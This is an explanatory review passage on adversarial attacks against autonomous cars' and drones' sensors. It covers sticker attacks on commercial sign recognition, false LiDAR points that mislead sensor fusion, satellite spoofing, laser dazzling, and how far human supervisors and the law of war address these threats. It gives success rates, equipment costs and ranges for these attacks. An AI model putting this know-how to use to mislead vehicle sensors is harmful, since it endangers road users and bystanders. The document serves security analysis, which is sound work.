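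Small errors can still have large effects. Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second in recorded driving data. The tracker handled the two types separately, so it started a new track for the motorcycle and dropped the old one for the car. The new track was too short for the prediction program to use, so the system had no forecast for a vehicle it could still detect. In another test, an error of less than a metre in the victim vehicle's own position made another vehicle seem about to accelerate towards it.

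Real driving software can also block an attack that works on a research prototype. Baidu's Apollo, for example, uses its neural prediction program only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. Elsewhere it mostly assumes that vehicles will follow their lanes. It may also make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving. In 2024, Lou and others placed objects around a parked car to make a prediction program forecast that the car would move, but Apollo would not have made a prediction for a parked car.

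Some errors matter only in certain situations. A missed stop sign is harmless at an empty junction, and a delayed detection matters only if something is approaching fast enough.

The graphs are useful for finding where an attack might stop, but they contain no probabilities, and experts drew them by hand. Fifteen specialists each checked the graph of a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated them correct or largely correct on every measure of correctness, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty.

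The controller at the end of the chain can absorb fast noise but not a steady error. Xiao and colleagues point out that errors accumulate when a sensor measures a rate of change. A gyroscope that is wrong by one degree a second puts the heading off by 60 degrees after a minute, unless another sensor corrects it. With an accelerometer, the position error grows with the square of the time, so a constant false acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared puts the position off by 180 metres after a minute, and the controller steers towards the wrong place. However, the software can use its latest motor commands to predict the movement, compare the prediction with the measured movement, and raise an alarm if they differ too much.

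### Sign attacks on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether published attacks work on cars that people can buy. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. One recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both.

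The group made stickers to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the cars, using methods that Eykholt and others published in 2018, Zhao and others in 2019, and Wei Jia and others in 2022. None of the three teams had released their code, so the group had to rebuild the methods. It could not examine the cars' own networks, so it computed the stickers against two public networks and then tried the stickers on the cars. The group tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and network, driving past the sign three times for each, in sunshine, at 5 mph (8 km/h), on the roof of a car park.

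Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, and both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against academic networks that the patterns had not been designed for.

| Method | Reported success on other academic networks | Combinations that worked on commercial cars | Frames in which it hid a stop sign from a known network | Calculated chance of hiding it for the whole approach |
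|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and others | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Zhao and others | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and others | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The method with the worst published record worked every time on one car, while the method with the best record never worked, so success on academic networks is a poor predictor of which products an attack will fool. Each combination was run only three times, and a sticker that works half the time would fail all three runs in one test out of eight. But 84 failures across 28 combinations are strong evidence that these attacks do not transfer well.

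Wang and colleagues think one reason is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary trackers typically drop an object within about three seconds of its disappearance.

A car with this kind of memory has to read the sign only once, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign must succeed at every moment of the approach. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign has to succeed only once. If the approach contains m moments at which the car could store a sign, and the attack works at each with probability x, then

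chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ

chance of creating a false one = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and m = 5, these are 3% and 97%. The last column of the table comes from a fuller version that accounts for the car's speed and for how the attack's success rate varies with distance. Jia and others' sticker hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. A car with a memory would read the sign at the longer distance and remember it.

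The formula treats the moments as independent, so it probably underestimates attacks whose successes come in clusters. The group also did not test false signs on the four cars, but the stop sign shown for half a second in an advertisement stopped a Tesla, which fits the idea that creating a sign is easier than hiding one.

Memory cannot fully explain the low success rate, because the one car without it was never fooled and both successful attacks were against a car that had it. The slow driving may also have helped the cars. At 5 mph a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, but only about 2 seconds at 30 mph, so at the lower speed it has many more chances to read the sign.

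The measure that Wang and colleagues call "system-level" covers only sign recognition. They recorded what the car displayed to the driver and did not test whether it braked. Their estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of US cars with sign recognition is also too high, because they added up all 2023 sales of five brands but tested only one model from each of four.

### How sensor fusion protects a car

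Fusion helps because an attack on one sensor usually leaves the others working. A car that vanishes from the LiDAR's point cloud may still appear in the camera image. Xiao and colleagues add that attacking several sensors at once is difficult even when they are the same type, because different models of motion sensor usually have different resonant frequencies.

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues measured this protection in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). They added as many as 200 false LiDAR points to recorded scenes, in places where the camera picture showed no car. Three of the four fusion programs generally reported a false car less than 5% of the time. The fourth, EPNet, was easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

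How much fusion helps also depends on what the car does when its sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker trying to hide an object or make a false one appear can fool the camera with probability 0.5 and, independently, the LiDAR with probability 0.1.

| Rule | Chance of hiding a real obstacle | Chance of creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor detects something | 5% | 55% |
| Brake only if both detect it | 55% | 5% |

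A car with two sensors can brake when either one detects something, or only when both do. The first rule is safer for pedestrians, but it lets an attacker stop the car by fooling the weaker sensor. Under the second, an attacker can keep the car from braking for a pedestrian by fooling only one sensor. Real systems weigh the evidence in more complicated ways, but they face the same trade-off.

### Fooling fusion through one sensor

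Hallyburton and colleagues then bypassed the protection without interfering with the camera. A single camera cannot measure distance directly, so a car in its picture could be anywhere in a pyramid-shaped region, or frustum, that widens away from the lens. In the frustum attack, the attacker puts false LiDAR points inside this region, in front of a real car or behind it. Because the points lie in the same direction as the car in the picture, the fusion program may combine the two and place the car at the wrong distance.

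In one example, a real car 25 metres away had 238 LiDAR points. Twenty false points, scattered at random about 7 metres behind it, made the program report the car there instead of at its real position. A following car might then brake too late.

The attack affected all eight programs the group studied, three that used only LiDAR and five that combined it with a camera. The group describes nearly 100% of target cars 15 to 40 metres away as attackable, meaning that at least one of many combinations of distance and number of points produced a false car. This is not the success rate of a single attempt, and an attacker on the road would not know which combination to use. Making the real car disappear was harder. With most programs, it was possible for about half of the cars at 35 metres.

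The group also showed with a real laser that it could move false points back and forth behind a parked car. The laser and the LiDAR, an old VLP-16, were both stationary. The attack tolerates some scatter, but the simulated points varied by only about 10 centimetres along the line of sight. The random timing of newer LiDARs can spread false points over metres, which might break up such a small cluster. In simulated driving with Apollo, the group reports that a sustained attack misled the car's tracking and control.

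A second camera or a radar might reveal that the distance is wrong. Some other defences made matters worse. One of them, CARLO (2020), rejects a detected object if many laser points appear to have passed through it. In simulations, Hallyburton and colleagues added false points behind real cars 50 metres away, and CARLO rejected more than 40% of those cars.

Fusion can also fail when one sensor dominates. A common method weights each measurement by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error. For a LiDAR position x_L and a satellite position x_G, the combined estimate is

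(x_L/σ_L² + x_G/σ_G²) / (1/σ_L² + 1/σ_G²)

If σ is 0.1 metres for the LiDAR and 1 metre for the satellite signal, a false satellite position 10 metres away moves the estimate by only 10 centimetres. If the LiDAR finds few landmarks and its σ rises to 2 metres, the same false signal moves the estimate by 8 metres. Shen and others used this effect against self-driving software in 2020 by spoofing the satellite signal when the other sensors' readings were uncertain. The heat lamp that hid pedestrians from networks combining thermal and ordinary pictures probably worked for a similar reason.

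### Fooling several sensors at once

Some attacks target all the sensors at once. In 2021 Cao and others designed a physical object that both a camera and a LiDAR failed to detect. In 2024 Zhu and others used objects, some wrapped in metal foil, that interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar. According to Khan and colleagues, both attacks assumed full knowledge of the target's software, which an attacker would rarely have for a commercial car.

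Khan and colleagues simulated the combined infrared and LiDAR attack mentioned earlier. They pasted a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded street scene to represent the laser's effect, and added matching LiDAR points at the same place. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car.

This is weak evidence that the attack would defeat fusion. Khan and colleagues describe one example and give no success rate. They call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but Hallyburton and colleagues list it as using only LiDAR. If Khan and colleagues used the standard version, the pasted photograph could not have affected the result. The photograph is also much sharper than anything an infrared laser is likely to draw on a street. An attacker would also have to synchronise the two signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds, which the simulation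 did automatically.

### Why there are so few road tests

Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, only 15 included real-world testing, and even fewer tried different weather and lighting. Only seven dealt with attacks on sensor fusion. Many papers recommend fusion as a defence against the attack they describe without testing whether it would work. Similarly, Zhang, Luo and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, only four of which had been tested against a system with sensor fusion.

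Khan and colleagues mainly blame cost and access. Road tests need a closed track, safety drivers and an expensive car full of instruments, and manufacturers keep their fusion software secret. Attacking several sensors also takes expertise in lasers, machine learning and car engineering, and few research groups have all three. Simulators are cheaper, but they were built to test ordinary driving and do not realistically model how a laser saturates a camera or how weather weakens the beam.

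Because these tests are missing, published results could overstate or understate how well an attack works. An attack that works on recorded data may fail in rain or at speed, and one that fails against a research program may work on a product. For example, the two stickers fooled a commercial car every time, although both methods had worked less than half the time on other academic networks.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

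A car that uses only cameras is immune to false laser echoes. Several cameras also give some protection against narrow beams and flickering lamps. But all of them record visible light, so a picture on a billboard can mislead every camera that has it in view.

A LiDAR or radar has different weaknesses from a camera, and this matters more than the number of sensors. But each added sensor also gives an attacker another possible target. Cheng and others showed in 2024 that attacking only the camera can still mislead a network that combines camera and LiDAR data.

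Mark Rober's painted-wall test came close to directly comparing a camera-only car with one that had LiDAR. But a painted wall is an ideal case for LiDAR, since the laser measures the distance to it. A stop sign shown on a screen would be a harder test. A fair comparison would use attacks on each kind of sensor and count both crashes and needless stops.

### Cars driven by one neural network

Zhang, Luo and colleagues leave cars driven by a single neural network out of their graphs and call such designs "unusual", although Tesla had been using one since 2024. Khan and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Chernikova and others on attacks against simpler networks of this kind, which predict a steering angle. The wall tests with Full Self-Driving also measured what the whole car did, but over only a few runs. FLASH removed the planned path from OpenPilot's screen. This is closer to a driving decision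 than a missed object is, but it is not a change in braking or steering.

Some of the conditions in the graphs should still apply. A phantom far from the road is unlikely to make any car brake, and one that lasts for a single frame may have little effect if the network also uses earlier pictures. It is harder to say where an error would stop. A network trained as a whole might learn to ignore mistakes that do not affect driving, but it may have no separate list of objects that another program could check against the LiDAR. An attacker who got a copy of the network could also compute a pattern that changes the steering directly.

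To find out whether a false reading leads to a wrong action, testers would have to compare how the same car steers and brakes with and without the attack. This requires closed tracks and safety drivers, which most academic laboratories lack.

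## How likely such attacks are and whether a person would catch them

Researchers have crashed a drone with sound, hidden a pedestrian from a LiDAR at 60 kilometres an hour and stopped a Tesla with an advertisement. For such attacks to be a serious danger to the public, four things have to be true:

1. An attacker can deliver the signal outside a laboratory.
2. The false reading survives long enough to change what the machine does.
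3. Somebody wants that result and has no easier way to get it.
4. Nobody intervenes in time.

If each of the four conditions held for half of the attacks in the literature, independently of the others, only one attack in 16 would be dangerous. But an attacker needs only one dangerous attack and can choose which to use. The second condition often fails, because trackers, memory and sensor fusion stop many errors before they affect the braking. The other three depend more on the people around the machine than on the machine itself.

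### What it takes to deliver the signal

Xiao and colleagues rated published out-of-band attacks by range, equipment price and size, and how much the attacker has to know about the sensor.

| Attack | Range shown | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic commands to a microphone | Up to about 20 m | Mostly cheap and often portable |
| Sound against motion sensors | Up to 7.7 m | Usually needs an audio amplifier, so it is hard to carry |
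| Laser that blinds a camera | More than 10 m | Can cost under $100 and fit in the hand |
| Laser that carries speech to a microphone | Up to 25 m | $1,000 to $5,000, with a tripod for long range |
| Radio interference | Often 10 cm or less | Often over $10,000 and bulky |

The best figures in a row of the table rarely belong to the same device. For example, the longest-range version of DolphinAttack needed 40 speakers, while the smartphone version worked only at close range. A laser pointer is cheap, but keeping it aimed at a distant lens usually requires a fixed mount. The ranges are also uncertain. Liu and colleagues give a range of 110 metres for the laser that carries speech, more than four times the figure in the table.

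Attacks that target motion sensors or use radio also require the attacker to know which frequencies affect the target. Xiao and colleagues warn that researchers tend to choose assumptions that favour the attack, which can make it look more practical than it is. But many researchers use laboratory equipment that does far more than the attack needs. A smartphone can replace a signal generator if the attack uses a single tone, so some of these attacks could become cheaper without any new discovery.

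The ratings do not cover in-band attacks. Hitting a LiDAR from a distance takes a motorised laser, an infrared camera and the skill to combine them. Printed patterns are much easier to deliver. A few stickers on a road need no power or aiming, and the attacker does not have to be there when the car arrives. The difficulty of delivery is therefore a strong reason to doubt that someone will crash a passing drone with a loudspeaker, but a weak reason to doubt attacks that use stickers and posters.

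### Motive and easier means

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from about 2022 by the US research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues give detailed reasons to doubt the third condition. They considered a scenario in which American forces used AI to find a valuable enemy vehicle in aerial video, radar images and intercepted speech, while the enemy tried to hide it. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because cheaper and more practical methods often work better.

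In one experiment, researchers with full knowledge of the three detectors they were trying to fool drove a Jeep through desert and dense vegetation while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). When they added computed patches to the image files, the detectors detected almost nothing. Printed patches on the Jeep stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

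Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch meant for a real surveillance aircraft would have to be at least as big as a football field, which is too big for anything that moves. The size needed depends on the aircraft's lens, because a camera that zoomed in until the Jeep looked as large as it did from 100 feet would record the patch just as clearly. But the attacker does not control the zoom, and the defender can run detectors at several scales.

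By one calculation, a patch that worked in 99% of frames would still let the detector find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. The real gaps could be longer because an attack's failures tend to cluster.

The RAND group also compared a computed attack with crude ones on software that identifies speakers by voice. The software was right 82% of the time on unaltered Mandarin recordings. Faint computed noise reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the computed noise was designed to fool speech transcription, not speaker identification. Still, an enemy who can get a bigger effect from static has little reason to seek the machine learning expertise that a computed attack requires.

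The same objection applies to civilian targets. A thief can break a window instead of sending a silent command to a smart lock. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) describes a man in Denver who boxed in robotaxis with traffic cones and pelted them with eggs. His car was registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival of Waymo's. He could stop the robotaxis with cones, so he didn't need a hidden attack on their sensors.

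RAND's conclusion applies only partly to cars on public roads. The study covered hiding things but not decoys, and many attacks on cars make the car detect something that is not there. A car also comes within a few metres of a road sign, from a direction the attacker knows in advance, so the attacker does not face the problem that made the patches on the Jeep fail.

Unlike a single act of sabotage, a cheap attack that can be repeated and denied can do harm even if it nearly always fails. If a mark misleads only one in 1,000 of the cars that could react to it, and 5,000 of these cars cross the junction each day, it misleads about five of them a day. The man with the cones had to be in the street each time, with a number plate that people could read. Stickers look like litter, and if a car swerves after crossing them, the police may blame the driver.

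Repeating an attack also helps the defender, because a manufacturer might notice five cars swerving at the same place. An attack that hides something is harder to discover, because to the defender nothing seems to have happened. Once the defender has found an attack, retraining the software against that example is usually easy. When Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, a detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on such images raised its precision to 56%.

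### Use outside research

The clearest documented use comes from the war in Ukraine. In 2023 Russia began covering parked bombers at its Engels-2 air base with tyres, and has also painted silhouettes of aircraft on the tarmac. Anyone looking at a satellite photograph can still see which shapes are bombers. In The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, says that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane.

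The article presents this as official confirmation that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that match what their sensors detect against stored images, but Moore's quoted words describe only the effect on software, and the article gives no success rate. The War Zone had earlier inferred, in *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack*, that new dark paint on Russian warships very likely served the same purpose.

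The use of tyres and paint supports RAND's view that crude methods come first. Moore is less confident than RAND that the defender can respond quickly. Zhang and colleagues at RAND expect a fix to take days or weeks to develop and hours to install. Moore describes a military that might spend six months retraining a model, only for the enemy to put something else on the wings the next day.

Many civilians are also willing to aim a bright light at a vehicle with people in it. The US Federal Aviation Administration had recorded 4,470 laser strikes on aircraft in 2026 by mid-September (Washenko, 2026, *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive year*). These strikes suggest that some people will do this with little to gain, so an argument that relies on attackers being rational may be too reassuring. However, the strikes are not attacks on machine sensors, and their number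 is falling.

Some of the evidence cited for real-world use comes from research. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) write in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that adversarial attacks "are now being systematically carried out" against working systems, but their example is a team of scientists who used a cheap projector to make a stop sign read as a 30 mph speed limit. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, calls such threats "not hypothetical" and cites Tencent's test on a Tesla's wipers. The wrapped Toyota at Def Con was also a public demonstration.

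There seems to be no well-documented case of a criminal using ultrasound, a laser or a computed pattern to crash a car or take over a voice assistant. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because news reports could easily miss such a case. A driver whose car brakes for an object that isn't there may never learn why, and the owner of a voice assistant would not hear a command sent by ultrasound or laser.

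### The person as a safeguard

The signals in these attacks deceive a machine but not a person, which suggests letting a person correct the machine. Amoroso and colleagues make this argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Neural networks have labelled slightly altered pictures of school buses as ostriches, a mistake a human operator would never make. An operator with real control over the weapon could therefore prevent a disastrous strike. Amoroso and colleagues call this the operator's "fail-safe" role.

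The claim that people are not deceived is mostly correct, as the experiments with slightly altered photographs suggest. But a person who is not deceived can correct the machine only if they also know that something is wrong, have time to act, and have control over the machine.

People do not notice these attacks, which keeps them from being fooled but also makes it hard for them to know when a machine has been fooled. A driver who sees an ordinary road has no warning that the car's software has detected a second lane that is not there. In MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019), Hava Siegelmann, who ran a US military research programme on such attacks, says they are dangerous because people cannot identify them: "It's like we're blind." The first sign is often the machine's behaviour, which leaves the person less time to respond.

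How much time a driver has to catch an error depends on the error. Suppose an attack hides a pedestrian from a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, or about 17 metres a second. Emergency braking takes about 20 metres, and the car travels another 22 metres if the driver needs 1.35 seconds to react to something unexpected. The driver therefore has to realise that something is wrong at least 42 metres before the pedestrian. A car that brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, would normally start braking at about 46 metres, which leaves the driver about a quarter of a second to notice that it has not. Drivers who watch the road and brake without waiting for the car do much better, but they are then doing the work the automation was meant to do.

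A false obstacle leaves even less time to react. In the University of Florida's driving test, projecting a pattern for half a second triggered emergency braking. The driver may see at once that the road is clear, but the car behind is already too close. Sometimes the person cannot intervene at all. The pilot of the DJI drone, for example, could not override its obstacle avoidance. Designers have a good reason to prevent overrides, since people often fail to see real obstacles.

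### What happens when people do supervise

Kyle Paul, who tested a Tesla Model Y against a painted wall, braked by hand every time the car failed to stop. Paul knew about the wall, so he was more prepared to brake than an ordinary driver would be. Tesla usually tells researchers that drivers must pay attention, but the US road safety regulator found in its Autopilot investigation that this safeguard was weak.

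An accident with no attacker gives some idea of how human supervision can fail. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. According to Zhang and colleagues' account of the official investigation, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. It discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement each time, so it never had enough history to predict that the pedestrian's path would cross the car's. The car had a human operator and the area was adequately lit, but the operator did not prevent the crash.

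None of the road tests described earlier measured how often an unsuspecting driver would have stepped in. Jing and colleagues came closest by comparing the time a Tesla took to swerve with typical reaction times, but they probably underestimated how long the swerve took. Attentive drivers might catch most of these errors at low speed, but this seems less likely at motorway speed or after an hour of uneventful automated driving.

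People who supervise a machine also need a reason to overrule it. Amoroso and colleagues point out that neural networks are mostly opaque to their users, so an operator often cannot tell why the machine has chosen a target. Software that explains the choice could help, but attackers can target it as well. In one study they describe, a slightly altered picture of a truck still got the right label, but the explanation attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky behind the truck, which would not help an operator decide whether to trust the system.

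### When the operator sees only the camera's picture

People who argue for a human safeguard assume that the person sees the real scene. A driver does, but a remote operator supervising a robotaxi or drone sees what the sensors send, so whether the operator can catch an error depends on where it arises.

If the camera records the scene correctly but the detector misidentifies what is in it, a remote operator is nearly as well placed to notice the error as someone in the street. If the video is sharp enough, a stop sign with stickers still looks like a stop sign on a monitor, and a pedestrian on a billboard still looks like a picture.

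If the attack changes the picture itself, it affects the operator as well as the machine. A heat lamp that hides a pedestrian from a thermal camera also hides the pedestrian from anyone watching that camera's video. Operators would also miss a pedestrian lost in glare or in a picture that FLASH has darkened. With infrared spots or flicker stripes, the operator would see marks that nobody in the street can see, but might still read the sign through them. The operator can at least tell that something is wrong from a black or striped picture, but not from a clean picture with a person missing.

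Weapons raise the same problem. Kwik imagines an operator who approves a strike on a friendly compound because manipulated inputs have distorted the operator's picture of the battlefield. Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge that a system that only advises a human can also be deceived and pass on false information. A remote operator is a safeguard only if they have a second source of information that the attack does not affect, such as another kind of sensor. None of the attack studies described earlier tested how many operators would notice corrupted video.

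### Lasers against drones

Soldiers have stronger motives to attack sensors than most civilians and fewer worries about being caught. In *The Emerging Artificial Intelligence Era Faces a Growing Threat*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, David Stoudt argues that the optical sensors of autonomous machines are especially vulnerable to lasers, and that even fairly weak lasers with simple optics might be effective weapons against them. Stoudt advises the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton on laser and microwave weapons, so he has a professional interest in the subject.

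An army with a powerful laser may not need to deceive a drone's sensors, because it can shoot the drone down. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026) quotes US military officials as saying that a high-energy laser brought down 11 drones at the border in less than two weeks. Dazzling a drone's camera takes far less power, so it may appeal most to forces that cannot afford such a laser.

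### Whether deceiving a weapon counts as an attack

The law of war generally permits deception, including camouflage, decoys and false radio messages. But an attacker must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions to spare civilians, and hold back if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. A pattern on a pair of sunglasses could make an autonomous weapon fire at a market, even though the pattern is not violent in itself. Kwik asks whether the attacker would then be the weapon's owner or the person who deceived it.

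Like deceiving an AI, a cyber attack is not violent in itself, and many lawyers judge it by its violent consequences. Kwik applies the same test to deceiving AI, and adds that the deceiver must have intended the harm or been able to foresee it.

| What the deceiver wants the weapon to do | Is the deception an attack? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
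| Waste its fire on anything else | Yes, if the deceiver could reasonably foresee harm |
| Make errors of any kind | Yes, if the deceiver could reasonably foresee harm |
| Overlook a target | Usually no |

On this view, using tyres to hide a bomber is ordinary camouflage. Dazzling an armed drone over an empty field would probably not be an attack on civilians in any sense, but someone who dazzled one over a town might well foresee that the drone's missile would hit a house.

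If the deception is an attack, the deceiver must weigh the likely harm to civilians and is responsible for failing to do so. This goes further than the *Oslo Manual* of 2020, a non-binding statement of the law by a group of experts. Under the manual, someone who interferes with a weapon may breach a general duty of care if they foresee, but do not intend, that it will strike indiscriminately as a result, but the attacker's duties stay with the weapon's owner. Kwik would transfer those duties to the deceiver, because even a careful owner may be unable to detect the pattern before the weapon fires.

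The owner must still test and monitor its weapons and withdraw any that have become unreliable, but it is responsible only for deceptions that it could have foreseen and identified. Even if a deception is not itself an attack, the deceiver must take care to spare civilians, and may not use one that will obviously make a weapon attack indiscriminately in a crowded street.

Foreseeability is a difficult test to apply to attacks on neural networks, because an attacker without access to the enemy's software often cannot predict which mistake a pattern will cause. A side that never tests its patterns could claim that it foresaw nothing. Kwik partly answers this by counting recklessness as well as certain knowledge, but accepts that many cases will depend on the circumstances. If both sides can plausibly say that the other was the attacker, both might fail to take the precautions that protect civilians.

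Whether a person supervises an autonomous weapon can also affect whether it is lawful to deceive it. The law forbids perfidy, which includes pretending to be a civilian in order to betray the enemy's trust. Kwik leans towards the view that soldiers do not commit perfidy by wearing a pattern that makes an autonomous weapon label them as civilians, because the rule is about deceiving people and a machine only executes its program. The case for perfidy is stronger if an operator calls off a strike because of the false label, since a person has then been deceived.
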